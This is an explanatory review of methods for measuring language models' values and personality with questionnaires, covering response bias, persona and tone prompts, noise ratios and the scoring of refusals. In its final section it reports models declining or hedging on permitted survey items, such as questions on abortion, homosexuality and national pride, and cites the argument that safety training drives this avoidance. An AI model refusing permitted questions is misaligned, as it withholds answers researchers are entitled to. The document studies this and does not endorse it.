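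The evidence for the WVS is only indirect. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, put 62 value questions to nine models, 25 times in the original form and 25 times with each of eleven changes to the prompt. For most models, the distribution of answers was less likely to stay exactly the same after a prompt change on ten-point questions than on four-point ones. But the ten-point questions cover different topics, and an exact match is less likely with ten options than with four.

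In pilot tests for her thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson gave ten-point WVS questions to Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The probabilities the models assigned to the ten points were noisy, flat or concentrated at the extremes, so she reduced these questions to two categories, such as abortion being justifiable or not, and recoded the human answers to match. After this recoding, a country where most people answer 6 looks the same as one where most answer 10. She tested the models in 2022, so current models may do better on ten-point questions.

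Long scales have limited benefits even for people. In the simulations in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025), adding points improved accuracy, but the improvement mostly levelled off between five and ten points. The gains shrank sooner when respondents made larger errors on longer scales, as LaMDA and PaLM seem to have done. By this standard, the six-point scales of the PVQ and the MFQ are a sensible length.

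### The midpoint

A six-point scale has no middle option. On the PVQ, the labels are also unbalanced, because four of the six express likeness. A model that gives 3 or 4 as a neutral answer is therefore rated as at least a little like every person the questionnaire describes.

A midpoint lets a model give a neutral answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality questionnaire written specially for models, which has five labelled points partly for this reason. The main reason was to match the scale of a human questionnaire, so that differences between the two could not come from the answer format.

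Models do not always use a midpoint when they should. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the models they tested often agreed or disagreed strongly with stories that left the answer open. These ratings cancelled out, so the average was close to neutral.

Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option to value questions whose scales had an even number of points and removed it from those with an odd number. This changed the answers more than removing "don't know" or adding an emotional appeal to the prompt. Some change is unavoidable when the midpoint is removed, because a model that had chosen it has to answer differently. Their measure of robustness is the share of questions whose answer distribution stays exactly the same, so it does not show how far a value score would move.

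### Numbers, words and the wording of the labels

Researchers also differ on which answer options to show the model and what form of answer to accept. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts a moral questionnaire that labels only points 1, 4 and 7 of its scale. The adapted prompt lists all seven numbers so that the model does not treat those three as the only options. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025), the PVQ options are phrases without numbers or letters, and "like me" becomes "like them". The templates in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) require an exact phrase, such as "Agree a little". One of them still contains the human form's instruction to "write a number next to each statement", which contradicts that requirement.

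No one seems to have directly compared words with numbers on the PVQ or MFQ yet, but the numbers themselves clearly affect models' ratings. When Jo and colleagues replaced scales such as 1 to 5 with scales such as −2 to +2, 20.3% of the texts changed category. The effect was largest for toxicity. The models apparently treated 0 as "not toxic", although it was the middle of the scale, and so rated more comments as highly toxic. Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference.

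Some scales, such as toxicity, run from absent to strong, while others, such as political leaning, run between two opposites. The relevance half of the MFQ is of the first kind, and researchers number it from either 0 or 1. A 0 may suggest absence more strongly than a 1 does, but whether this changes a model's moral profile is an open question.

The verbal labels on a scale, which survey researchers call anchors, also affect scores. Johnson found that models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", although the two mean nearly the same. She doesn't report how strong this preference was, and the finding also comes from the 2022 tests. If current models share this preference, it would affect comparisons between PVQ versions, because the older ones use "somewhat like me" where the PVQ-RR uses "moderately like me".

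The models sometimes gave almost no probability to labels containing "rather", whatever the question. This is a problem for the WVS, where "rather important" is the second-highest answer. A model that rarely chooses that label has to express mild approval with another one, and may choose "very important", which the models favoured anyway.

To correct for such preferences, Johnson measured the probability of each label before giving the model any real question, then divided the later probabilities by this baseline. If a model gives "very important" a 60% probability with no real question and 66% when asked about religion, most of the 66% has nothing to do with religion. The correction roughly halved PaLM's probability of calling religion very important. It also moved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 0.59 to 0.78 on the traditional–secular axis of the cultural map.

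One passage of the thesis describes an extra step that replaces the model's baseline with one taken from human WVS answers. If Johnson applied this step, it would have moved the model's results closer to the human results she was comparing them with, and so would account for some of the resemblance.

Removing an option that a model hardly uses can change the scores of the others. In Johnson's example, a model asked how important family is assigns 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important" from the list changes these figures to 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, although neither label has changed.

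No set of anchors is neutral, so a researcher can vary them. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) varies them for personality items, using scales that start at "disagree strongly" in some versions of the prompt and "very inaccurate" in others.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

A preference for high numbers or emphatic labels can push all of a model's ratings in the same direction. Psychologists call this a response bias, and they detect it with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait being measured. A tidy person should agree with "I keep my desk in order" and disagree with "I leave my things lying around". Someone who agrees with both is probably responding to something other than the content.

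Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as an equation:

answer = m + k(trait − m) + bias + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, and *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. Reversing an item flips the direction of the trait's effect on the answer, but not the direction of the bias.

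Take a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5, and ignore the noise. The table compares two invented respondents.

| | Trait 4.5, bias +1 | Trait 5.5, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Forward item | 3.5 + 1 + 1 = 5.5 | 3.5 + 2 + 0 = 5.5 |
| Reversed item | 3.5 − 1 + 1 = 3.5 | 3.5 − 2 + 0 = 1.5 |

The forward item alone cannot distinguish the two respondents, but both items together can. For the respondent with the bias, half the difference between the answers is (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1, so the trait is 1 point above the midpoint, at 4.5. Half the sum is (5.5 + 3.5)/2 = 4.5, which is also 1 point above the midpoint, so the bias is 1. The same steps give the other respondent a trait of 5.5 and a bias of 0.

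The equation can also be applied to a whole group by correlating respondents' averages on the forward items with their averages on the reversed ones. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, which raises one average and lowers the other, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both averages in the same direction. If the correlation is *r*, bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance that trait and bias produce between respondents.

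### What 56 models did

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat-trained models (46 open and 10 proprietary) a 300-item questionnaire measuring the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. They presented each item in a fresh conversation, used greedy decoding, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

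| | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reversed averages, across the five traits | +.61 to +.81 | −.69 to −.82 |
| Share of between-respondent variance due to bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

Five models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations are lower but still positive for every trait, ranging from +.55 to +.74. Reversed items often contain a "not", which models sometimes misread, but leaving those items out changed little.

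These percentages describe differences between models. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to the differences, and even a small bias would account for nearly all of them. Bias could therefore have a high share even if every model had the same strong trait. The estimates of Meyer and colleagues count against this explanation, because most models lie close to the midpoint of each trait.

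Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the strength of the bias was between −.14 and −.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4 available in spring 2026, were less biased. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten proprietary models.

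The study also covers 24 measures of risk preference, from questionnaires to choices between lotteries, for a total of 29 instruments. Some have no reversed items, while in others half are reversed. The more reversed items an instrument had, the less its items agreed with one another in the models' answers, with a correlation of −.95 across instruments, against −.41 in people. With few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a well-measured trait. When half the items were reversed, agreement fell to about zero.

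Reversing the answer scale for every item did not remove this pattern. A model that tends to choose high numbers still does so on a reversed scale, and all its answers still shift together. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half of a questionnaire's items, but they have not tested this.

Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain the bias.

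Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for acquiescence bias in answers to questions about legal texts. He concludes that five models tended to say "no" in English, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. His counts suggest otherwise. When he asks whether a model disagrees that a clause is valid, "no" means "valid", but he compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose "void" when offered "valid" and "void".

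A fairer check is to treat "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" as a forward and a reversed item. Llama 3.1 8B said it agreed on 2,279 of 3,394 questions, so it should have said it disagreed on the other 1,115, but it said it disagreed on 2,004. Across the two versions, 63% of its answers were "yes", compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. The figure was between 60% and 65% for the other three open models and 49% for GPT-4o. The open models Braun tested therefore leaned towards "yes", though the double negative may have confused them.

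### What follows for the PVQ and the MFQ

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, not values. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, so we can't infer its size on value items from either. It is still a concern for value questionnaires because the PVQ, like the MFQ, has no reverse-keyed items. Each portrait describes someone who holds the value, and a higher rating always means a higher score.

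If *k* = +1 for every item and there is no noise, the equation reduces to trait plus bias. When the bias is the same on every item, centring removes it, so conclusions about priorities still hold. A researcher can say that a model rates benevolence above power, or that the gap is wider in one model than in another. The same is true of the MFQ, even if its relevance and agreement halves have different biases. Each foundation has three items in each half, so every foundation score shifts by the same amount and differences such as care minus purity do not change.

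Centring the scores does not show how strongly a model holds a value in absolute terms. A raw benevolence score of 5 may reflect a strong value or a moderate one with a bias of +1. Centring cannot distinguish the two because it removes the model's general level of endorsement along with the bias. The same problem affects claims, based on raw MFQ scores, that a model cares more about purity than the average American does.

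Bias alone could produce high reliability in the raw scores. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between two items across models was .61. The PVQ-RR uses three items for each of its nineteen values, and three items with that correlation give an alpha of .82, which is higher than the .77 the PVQ-RR averages in people.

Centring also fails when the bias varies between items. A model is probably most likely to fall back on a favourite number where it has no clear view. Suppose that, without this bias, a model would rate helping others at 4 and having a good time at 3. If it is sure about the first but answers the second with its favourite number, 5, having a good time scores higher than helping others, and centring doesn't change that order. A model that gives every item the same number is easier to spot, because all its centred scores are zero.

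The WVS happens to be partly protected against a model's preference for low numbers. On the traditional–secular axis of the cultural map, a low number is a traditional answer to the questions about nationality ("very proud") and abortion ("never justifiable"), but a secular answer to the question about God ("not at all important"). The preference therefore pushes scores on these items in different directions, though nothing ensures that the effects balance.

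### Can opposed values replace reversed items?

A power item is a poor substitute for a reversed universalism item, even though the two values conflict in Schwartz's circle. The substitution would work only if someone 1.5 points above the midpoint on universalism were also 1.5 points below it on power, and people's ratings are not that symmetrical. An unbiased respondent might rate universalism at 5 and power at 2.5. The average is 3.75, so with a midpoint of 3.5 the formula would give a false bias of +0.25. The false bias would be much larger for someone who values both highly.

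Raw scores for opposed values can still help detect response bias. If a new template raises a model's raw scores for universalism and power by similar amounts, response bias is a more plausible cause than a change in two conflicting values. The same applies if both raw scores rise and fall together across a group of models. This check needs raw scores because centring itself creates negative correlations. If the centred scores for ten values have equal variance and sum to zero, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, or about −.11, even when the answers are random.

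The difference between a model's universalism and power scores is more trustworthy than their sum, because a bias that shifts both scores equally doesn't change the difference. The difference also shows which side of the conflict the model favours. To measure the bias itself, researchers would have to write portraits of people who reject a value, such as someone who does not care about being rich, and first check with human respondents that these measure the same value as the originals. Reversing the scale on half the items would be easier, but it would expose only a preference for certain numbers or positions, not a tendency to choose "like me" wherever it appears.

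## How do instructions, assigned roles and tone change the profile?

Many survey questions make no sense for a language model. The WVS, for example, asks how proud respondents are of their nationality and what the aims of "this country" should be, but a model has no nationality or country. Researchers therefore often tell the model whom to answer as before the first item, and the resulting profile depends on whom they choose.

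### Whose values does the question ask about?

With no identity line in the prompt, a model answering the PVQ rates how much each person described is like itself. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince borrow a prompt that tells the model its creators designed it to have a certain personality style, then asks how well each statement fits that style. A model could answer this from what it has read about its developer's intentions, whether or not it behaves that way. "You are an average human being" turns the same item into a question about people in general, so the best answer is whatever most people say. If the prompt gives only a title and a surname, the model has little to base its answers on except stereotypes about gender and ethnicity.

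Leaving out the line that tells a model what it is can also affect its answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) takes one of its identity prompts from the first line of ChatGPT's web version, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Researchers who use a model through its programming interface (API) start without such a line unless they add it, so the model they survey may answer slightly differently from the one the public uses.

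Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several framings in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, and measured how far each answer moved from the model's answer to the plain English question. A shift of 1 would span the whole scale.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
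|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question in the country's language | 0.137 | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| States that the user is from the country | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.169 |
| Asks the model to answer as a person from the country | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Asks the model to predict such a person's answer | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.255 |

All four models moved further when they predicted a person's answer than when they played the person, although the last two prompts seem to ask for the same thing. GPT-5.4's predictions closed 21% of the distance between its plain answers and the real survey answers of the country's population, while role-play closed 9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both figures were 6%. No prompt could close the whole distance, because Wedgwood and colleagues compare a single answer with the spread of answers in a population. But a model that plays a Jordanian apparently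 still gives some of its own default answers, so a researcher who reports "the model's view of Jordanian values" has to say whether the model was predicting an answer or playing the person.

The language of the question changed the answers even when the prompt named no country, but the overall profile can stay similar. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports correlations of at least .954 between models' profiles on the English and Chinese versions of the 40-item PVQ. Even with correlations that high, many individual answers could still differ slightly.

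A role without information about values may have little effect. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, one-sentence system prompts such as "You are an AI agent" and "You are a philosopher." Neither prompt noticeably changed the models' answers on whether the world is good, safe, enticing or alive. When assigned the role of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, the models rated the world as somewhat less good and less safe. On a second survey, with forced choices about human nature, authority and morality, the roles had larger effects, and the tax accountant role again had the largest. Both surveys measure beliefs about the world rather than values, but they are among the few tests of one-sentence roles on models from the second half of 2026.

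Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also seems to have little effect. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models received half of a participant's answers and had to fill in the rest. The results barely differed between "You are a consistent survey respondent" and longer versions that mentioned the participant's values and lifestyle. But when models were told to contradict the earlier answers, their agreement with the participant fell below chance. The wording may matter less in this task than in an ordinary questionnaire, because the earlier answers already describe the person.

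The pronoun in a questionnaire item can suggest a role. Hyland and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the PVQ-RR 300 times each in gender-neutral, feminine and masculine wording. The feminine wording significantly changed 8 of the 19 value scores relative to the neutral wording, and the masculine wording changed 5. Both gendered wordings lowered the score for power over others, so the change doesn't simply follow a stereotype of powerful men. Some of the significant differences are small, since 300 runs per version are enough to detect small effects.

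### Friendly and blunt prompts

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) varied tone and identity together. They put ten IVS questions to twelve models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters). They asked each question under 30 system prompts, ten in each of three tones. All 30 described the model as a human respondent, such as "an average human being", "a typical person" or "a world citizen".

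The standard prompts add only that this person is responding to a survey question. The friendly ones include lines like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the ones Nguyen and Ahmad call combative include "Be direct and give your candid response". None of the combative prompts is hostile. They also change more than the tone, since a model told to be both an average human being and candid may drop that role and give its own default view.

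Nguyen and Ahmad then placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which they calibrated on 88 countries. Its horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and its vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational ones. For each tone, they averaged each model's position over the ten wordings.

Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard tone (2.39 units). Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative prompts both pushed models towards self-expression and secular-rational values. So if one study uses a friendly prompt and another a neutral one, the effect of tone could look like a difference between their models.

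Both extremes should be read with some caution. Mistral-7B gave usable answers about God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so its positions in the three tones may rest on different sets of wordings. Qwen2.5-3B always gave the same answer to nine of the ten questions, but it scored so high on the secular-rational axis that it falls outside the map Nguyen and Ahmad drew.

Tone appears to matter less for questions with a correct answer. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude, neutral and very polite prompts on exam questions. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout usually scored a little lower when the prompt was very rude, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. This fits the earlier finding that a small change to the prompt alters an answer more easily when a model does not clearly favour one option. The comparison is loose because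 the two studies share only one model and measure different things.

### Is the difference between models larger than the noise?

If tone can move a model this far, a difference between two models may not mean much. Nguyen and Ahmad check this with a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first, σ_seed, measures how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, and σ_prompt measures how much they vary across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, measures how much the average answers of the twelve models vary. If the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models' averages do.

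Mistral-7B's answers on the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, vary by 2.26 between seeds and by 3.74 between prompts, while the models' averages have a spread of 1.90. The combined variation is 3.16 times that spread ((2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90), so a single answer from Mistral-7B is very weak evidence of how it compares with the other models.

The ratio exceeds 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, or 42%. Three further pairs have no ratio because the model refused to answer. GPT-4o's ratio exceeds 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's on only two, so larger models aren't necessarily steadier.

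The 42% depends on several choices, including which models are on the panel. σ_culture measures differences between these twelve models, not between cultures. Phi3-Mini's ratio on the justifiability of homosexuality is 2.91 / 2.16 = 1.35. If adding a few models with extreme answers raised the spread from 2.16 to 3, Phi3-Mini would pass with the same answers. If all the models on the panel agreed, even slight noise would exceed the spread and make a model fail.

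Nguyen and Ahmad also make the ratio larger by adding the two standard deviations, σ_seed + σ_prompt, which they chose deliberately as an upper bound. For independent sources of noise, the usual formula is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), because the variances add. Using it lowers GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride from 1.18 to 0.86.

Nguyen and Ahmad ran the open models at temperature 0 when they varied the prompt, but left the OpenAI models at their default temperature. Some of GPT-4o's measured sensitivity to prompts may be sampling noise, which the formula counts twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6's API has no seed setting, so its σ_seed is zero on every question, and its ratios are too low if its answers vary between runs.

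The ratio also describes a single answer, and averaging over prompts reduces the noise. Mistral-7B's 18 usable answers about God have a standard deviation of 3.74, so their mean has a standard error of about 3.74 / √18 = 0.9, less than half the 1.90 between models. This estimate is rough because the prompts resemble one another and are not a random sample of possible prompts. Still, a high ratio is a strong argument against using one prompt and a much weaker one against averaging over thirty. Averaging cannot remove the effect of a choice that all thirty share, such as giving the model the role of a human being.

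### Which roles make the answers hang together?

Rozen and colleagues asked whether assigning a model different roles makes its value scores correlate with each other as they do across people. People who care more than others about self-direction tend to care more about stimulation, which is next to it in Schwartz's circle of values, and less about conformity, which is opposite. If roles have this effect, the answers a model gives when playing 300 different people should show the same pattern.

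To test this, Rozen and colleagues had six models from 2023 and 2024 complete the PVQ-RR 300 times with each of five prompts. For every pair of the 19 values, they computed the correlation between their scores across the 300 sessions. They then drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together, rotated and shifted it to match a map made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances between matching points. A perfect match would give a sum of 0. The table gives the lowest and highest sums across the six models, each tested at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

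| Prompt | What the model learns about its role | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | A title and a surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Generated persona | Two or three sentences that the model wrote itself | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | One value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

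The Value Anchor prompt gave the closest match in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. It tied with the generated personas in one GPT-4 combination and came second to the demographic prompt in one Gemma 2 27B combination.

The basic prompt did badly because it was the same in every session, so nothing made one session's respondent more traditional or more ambitious than another's. The answers then barely vary, or vary only at random, so they don't form the circle. Adding names made GPT-4's answers vary only a little more. At temperature 0, five of the 19 values tied for first place in its average profile, probably because it gave their items the highest rating regardless of the name.

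A value anchor in the prompt creates the missing differences between sessions. When the prompt named one value, the models rated that value highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the opposite values lowest, so the scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle of values. If one session has an anchor about caring for others and the next has one about authority over them, benevolence and universalism score high in the first session and low in the second, while power scores low and then high. Over many sessions, benevolence and universalism therefore correlate positively with each other and negatively with power.

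Some of this is repetition, since one anchor, "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution", has almost the exact wording of a PVQ-RR item. But the prompt doesn't mention the other 18 values, so the models must have learned elsewhere which values go together. They can therefore play a person with coherent values when the prompt supplies one of them, though this doesn't show that they have such values without the role. Rozen and colleagues conclude from the results with the basic prompt that a model is not an "individual" with coherent priorities.

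The average order of the values depended less on the prompt. For many combinations of model and prompt, its correlation with the human order was above .8, with benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt. A study that reports only this order could miss that the answers within a session don't fit together.

Hyland and colleagues repeated the exercise on GPT-4o-mini with personas for and against each of Schwartz's ten basic values, using three descriptive words per persona. All 20 personas moved their target values in the intended direction compared with "a neutral individual", and personas with neighbouring values produced similar profiles. A persona against stimulation, for example, answered much like one for conformity.

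Hyland and colleagues also compared sending GPT-4o-mini all 57 items in one prompt with sending each item separately. Over the 300 runs, 16 of the 19 values had a Cronbach's alpha of at least .60 with the single prompt, and none did with separate prompts. The researchers conclude that the model needs context to reason coherently about values. But with the same instructions every time, answers from separate sessions would be uncorrelated even if the model had perfectly stable values.

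### How far do personas move moral scores?

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) separates how much ratings vary between personas from how much they vary when the same persona repeats an item. Fifteen models rated the MFQ's 30 scored items from 0 to 5 as each of 100 personas, answering each item ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

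*Moral robustness* measures how steady the answers are within a role. Costa and colleagues take the standard deviation of the ten answers that one persona gives to one item, average it over all personas and items, and divide 1 by the result. *Moral susceptibility* measures how much the answers vary between roles. For each item, they compute every persona's mean answer and take the standard deviation of these means, then average over the items. If three personas gave mean answers of 1, 3 and 5 to an item, the standard deviation for that item would be 1.63.

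Robustness ranges from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dividing 1 by a small number exaggerates this gap. On the rating scale, Claude's answers vary by about 0.01 points between repetitions and DeepSeek V3's by about 0.31. Robustness here measures consistency between repetitions, not resistance to a role, so a model could adopt every persona completely and still be perfectly robust if it played each one the same way every time.

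Susceptibility varies much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The role therefore has a larger effect than the noise in every model, even in DeepSeek V3, where the figures are 0.70 points for the role and 0.31 for the noise. The role can also change the order of the foundations, as shown by three personas that Costa and colleagues picked for their large effects. The scores for these personas are averages over the models.

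| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Persona 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Persona 86 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

Without a persona, fairness scores highest and purity lowest. As persona 25, the models put authority first, purity second and fairness last.

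Model family accounted for 96% of the differences in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), but its effect on susceptibility was not statistically significant. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the earlier pre-training stage. The evidence for this is thin because families differ in both stages, and with 15 models in six families, a real effect on susceptibility could easily go undetected.

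Other personas barely move the scores. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the MFQ and the PVQ-RR with 200 random personas for each, built from demographic details such as age, income, religion, occupation and country. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question fell on a single option across personas.

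They call this *inertia* and measure it with an entropy-based index of how concentrated the answers are. The index is 1 if all answers fall on the same one of the six options, 0 if they spread evenly over all of them, and 0.61 if they split evenly between two. On the MFQ, it averaged 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for care, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity.

Lee and colleagues attribute the inertia to a built-in orientation that personas cannot override. One of their arguments is that three sets of random personas gave almost identical average profiles, with correlations above .99 for most models. But three random samples of a few hundred people from one population would also have similar averages, however much the people differed. Lee and colleagues also put the items in random order and report a correlation of .77 with the original results. The five foundation scores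 they print for the two orders correlate at only about .49, so the .77 may have been calculated from individual items.

There is also no data on how much real people with these demographic details differ, so a reader cannot tell whether the models varied too little. People of all ages and incomes tend to condemn cruelty, so even a realistic simulation would show little variation on care.

A persona's religion did affect its score on tradition. In the three models for which Lee and colleagues could analyse this, non-religious personas averaged 2.48 and Orthodox Christian ones 4.32, on a scale from 1 to 6. Sex made almost no difference to any value. Similarly, Rozen and colleagues found that a stated value shaped the answers more reliably than an age and a hobby did. The difference by religion may also reflect a learned stereotype that religious people are traditional.

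The contrast between foundations also appears in the newer models that Costa and colleagues tested. In all 15 models, fairness scores varied less across personas than the average item did, and in 13 of them care scores did too. The scale's upper limit may partly explain this, because most of the models already rate care above 4 out of 5 without a persona.

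## What happens when the model refuses to answer?

Some models refuse to play an assigned role. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the tax accountant role in all 173 recorded runs, objecting that helping clients evade taxes was illegal. It answered all eighteen items in the other three roles. The results for the tax accountant therefore come from seven models instead of eight. Other models accept the prompt but decline particular items, and the researcher has to decide what to record for the missing answers.

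### Four kinds of reply

Suppose a model has to rate its agreement with "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" from 1 to 6. These invented replies would all cause trouble for a program that expects a single number.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | I can't answer that. |
| Disclaimer, then an answer | As an AI I have no personal views, but I would choose 4. |
| Neutral answer | Some traditions prize chastity and others don't, and both have good reasons. |
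| Unparseable answer | Mostly agree, depending on the context. |

The second reply contains a usable rating, but a program that treats "As an AI" as a sign of refusal would discard it. The third is a legitimate answer on a scale with a midpoint, but the MFQ and the PVQ don't have one. The fourth expresses a view that doesn't match any option.

Outright refusals can be a small minority of the replies a program rejects. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, read 100 replies in which ten models had failed to choose an option on the Political Compass Test. In 95 of them, the model said it could not express an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. Similarly, the software used in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals,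 but in 118 of them the model had discussed the moral question and declined to rate it on a numeric scale.

Researchers also disagree about whether a neutral answer counts as a refusal. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), on that year's Swedish election, has separate categories for neutral texts and refusals. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. The same balanced paragraph would count as a refusal only in the second study, so refusal rates are comparable only between studies that define refusal the same way.

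### Six ways to deal with the gap

The simplest way to handle a refusal is to drop the item and average the rest. Didenko and colleagues exclude refusals from their main analysis, then check the results by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that item.

Another option is to repeat the question. With greedy decoding the model should refuse again, but with sampling it may eventually answer. A model that refuses nine times out of ten has an 88% chance of answering at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰), but the resulting score would be based on a reply the model rarely gives.

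The researcher can also impute the answer, or fill it in with an estimate such as the midpoint of the scale. Alternatively, the researcher can spread the refusal over all the options, adding one sixth of an answer to each point of a six-point scale. Both methods give the same average, 3.5, but the choice matters if the researcher compares whole distributions of answers, as WVS studies often do. Midpoint imputation makes the model look moderate and consistent, while spreading makes it look divided.

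The last two treatments change the prompt. The researcher can reword the item so that the model no longer refuses, as Libovický did with the WVS, or tell the model to choose an answer and not refuse.

How researchers handle refusals can change a model's value profile considerably. Universalism has six items in the 40-item PVQ. Suppose a model answers four of them with 6, 5, 6 and 5, where 6 means "very much like me", and declines the other two. When told that it must choose, it answers those two with 2 and 3. Its mean Universalism score is 5.5 if researchers leave out the two refused items and 4.5 if they include the forced answers.

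| Treatment | Calculation | Universalism score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the two items | 22 / 4 | 5.50 |
| Impute the midpoint | (22 + 3.5 + 3.5) / 6 | 4.83 |
| Force an answer | (22 + 2 + 3) / 6 | 4.50 |

If the model's benevolence score is 5.0, universalism ranks above benevolence when the researcher drops the unanswered items and below it under the other two treatments. A more cautious researcher could report the range of possible scores. Universalism would score 4.0 if both missing answers were 1 and 5.67 if both were 6. The benevolence score falls inside this range, so the researcher can't tell from the four answers which value ranks higher.

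Scoring refusals as the midpoint of the scale can also hide large differences in behaviour. Timoneda gives the example of a 0-to-10 scale for views on abortion. A model that refuses every question, one that always gives a balanced answer, and one that agrees with every user could all average 5.

### Refusals are not random

Models tend to skip particular items rather than random ones, so dropping the skipped items can distort the results. In the cultural-map study by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the items on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. The map requires answers to all ten questions, so neither model has a position on it.

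Nguyen and Ahmad argue that safety training makes models avoid the questions that best separate cultures. This is plausible for Llama, but they did not compare the models with versions that lack this training. They also count as refusals any replies that their program could not parse, so some of the refusals may be formatting failures.

They did test imputation on AceGPT. Filling the gap with a zero put the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They present this only as an illustration and don't endorse the method. They describe the zero as the midpoint of the scale, but if they inserted it after standardising the answers, it represents the average country. They also warn against treating a refusal as an answer with no variation, because that would make a model that always refuses look perfectly reliable.

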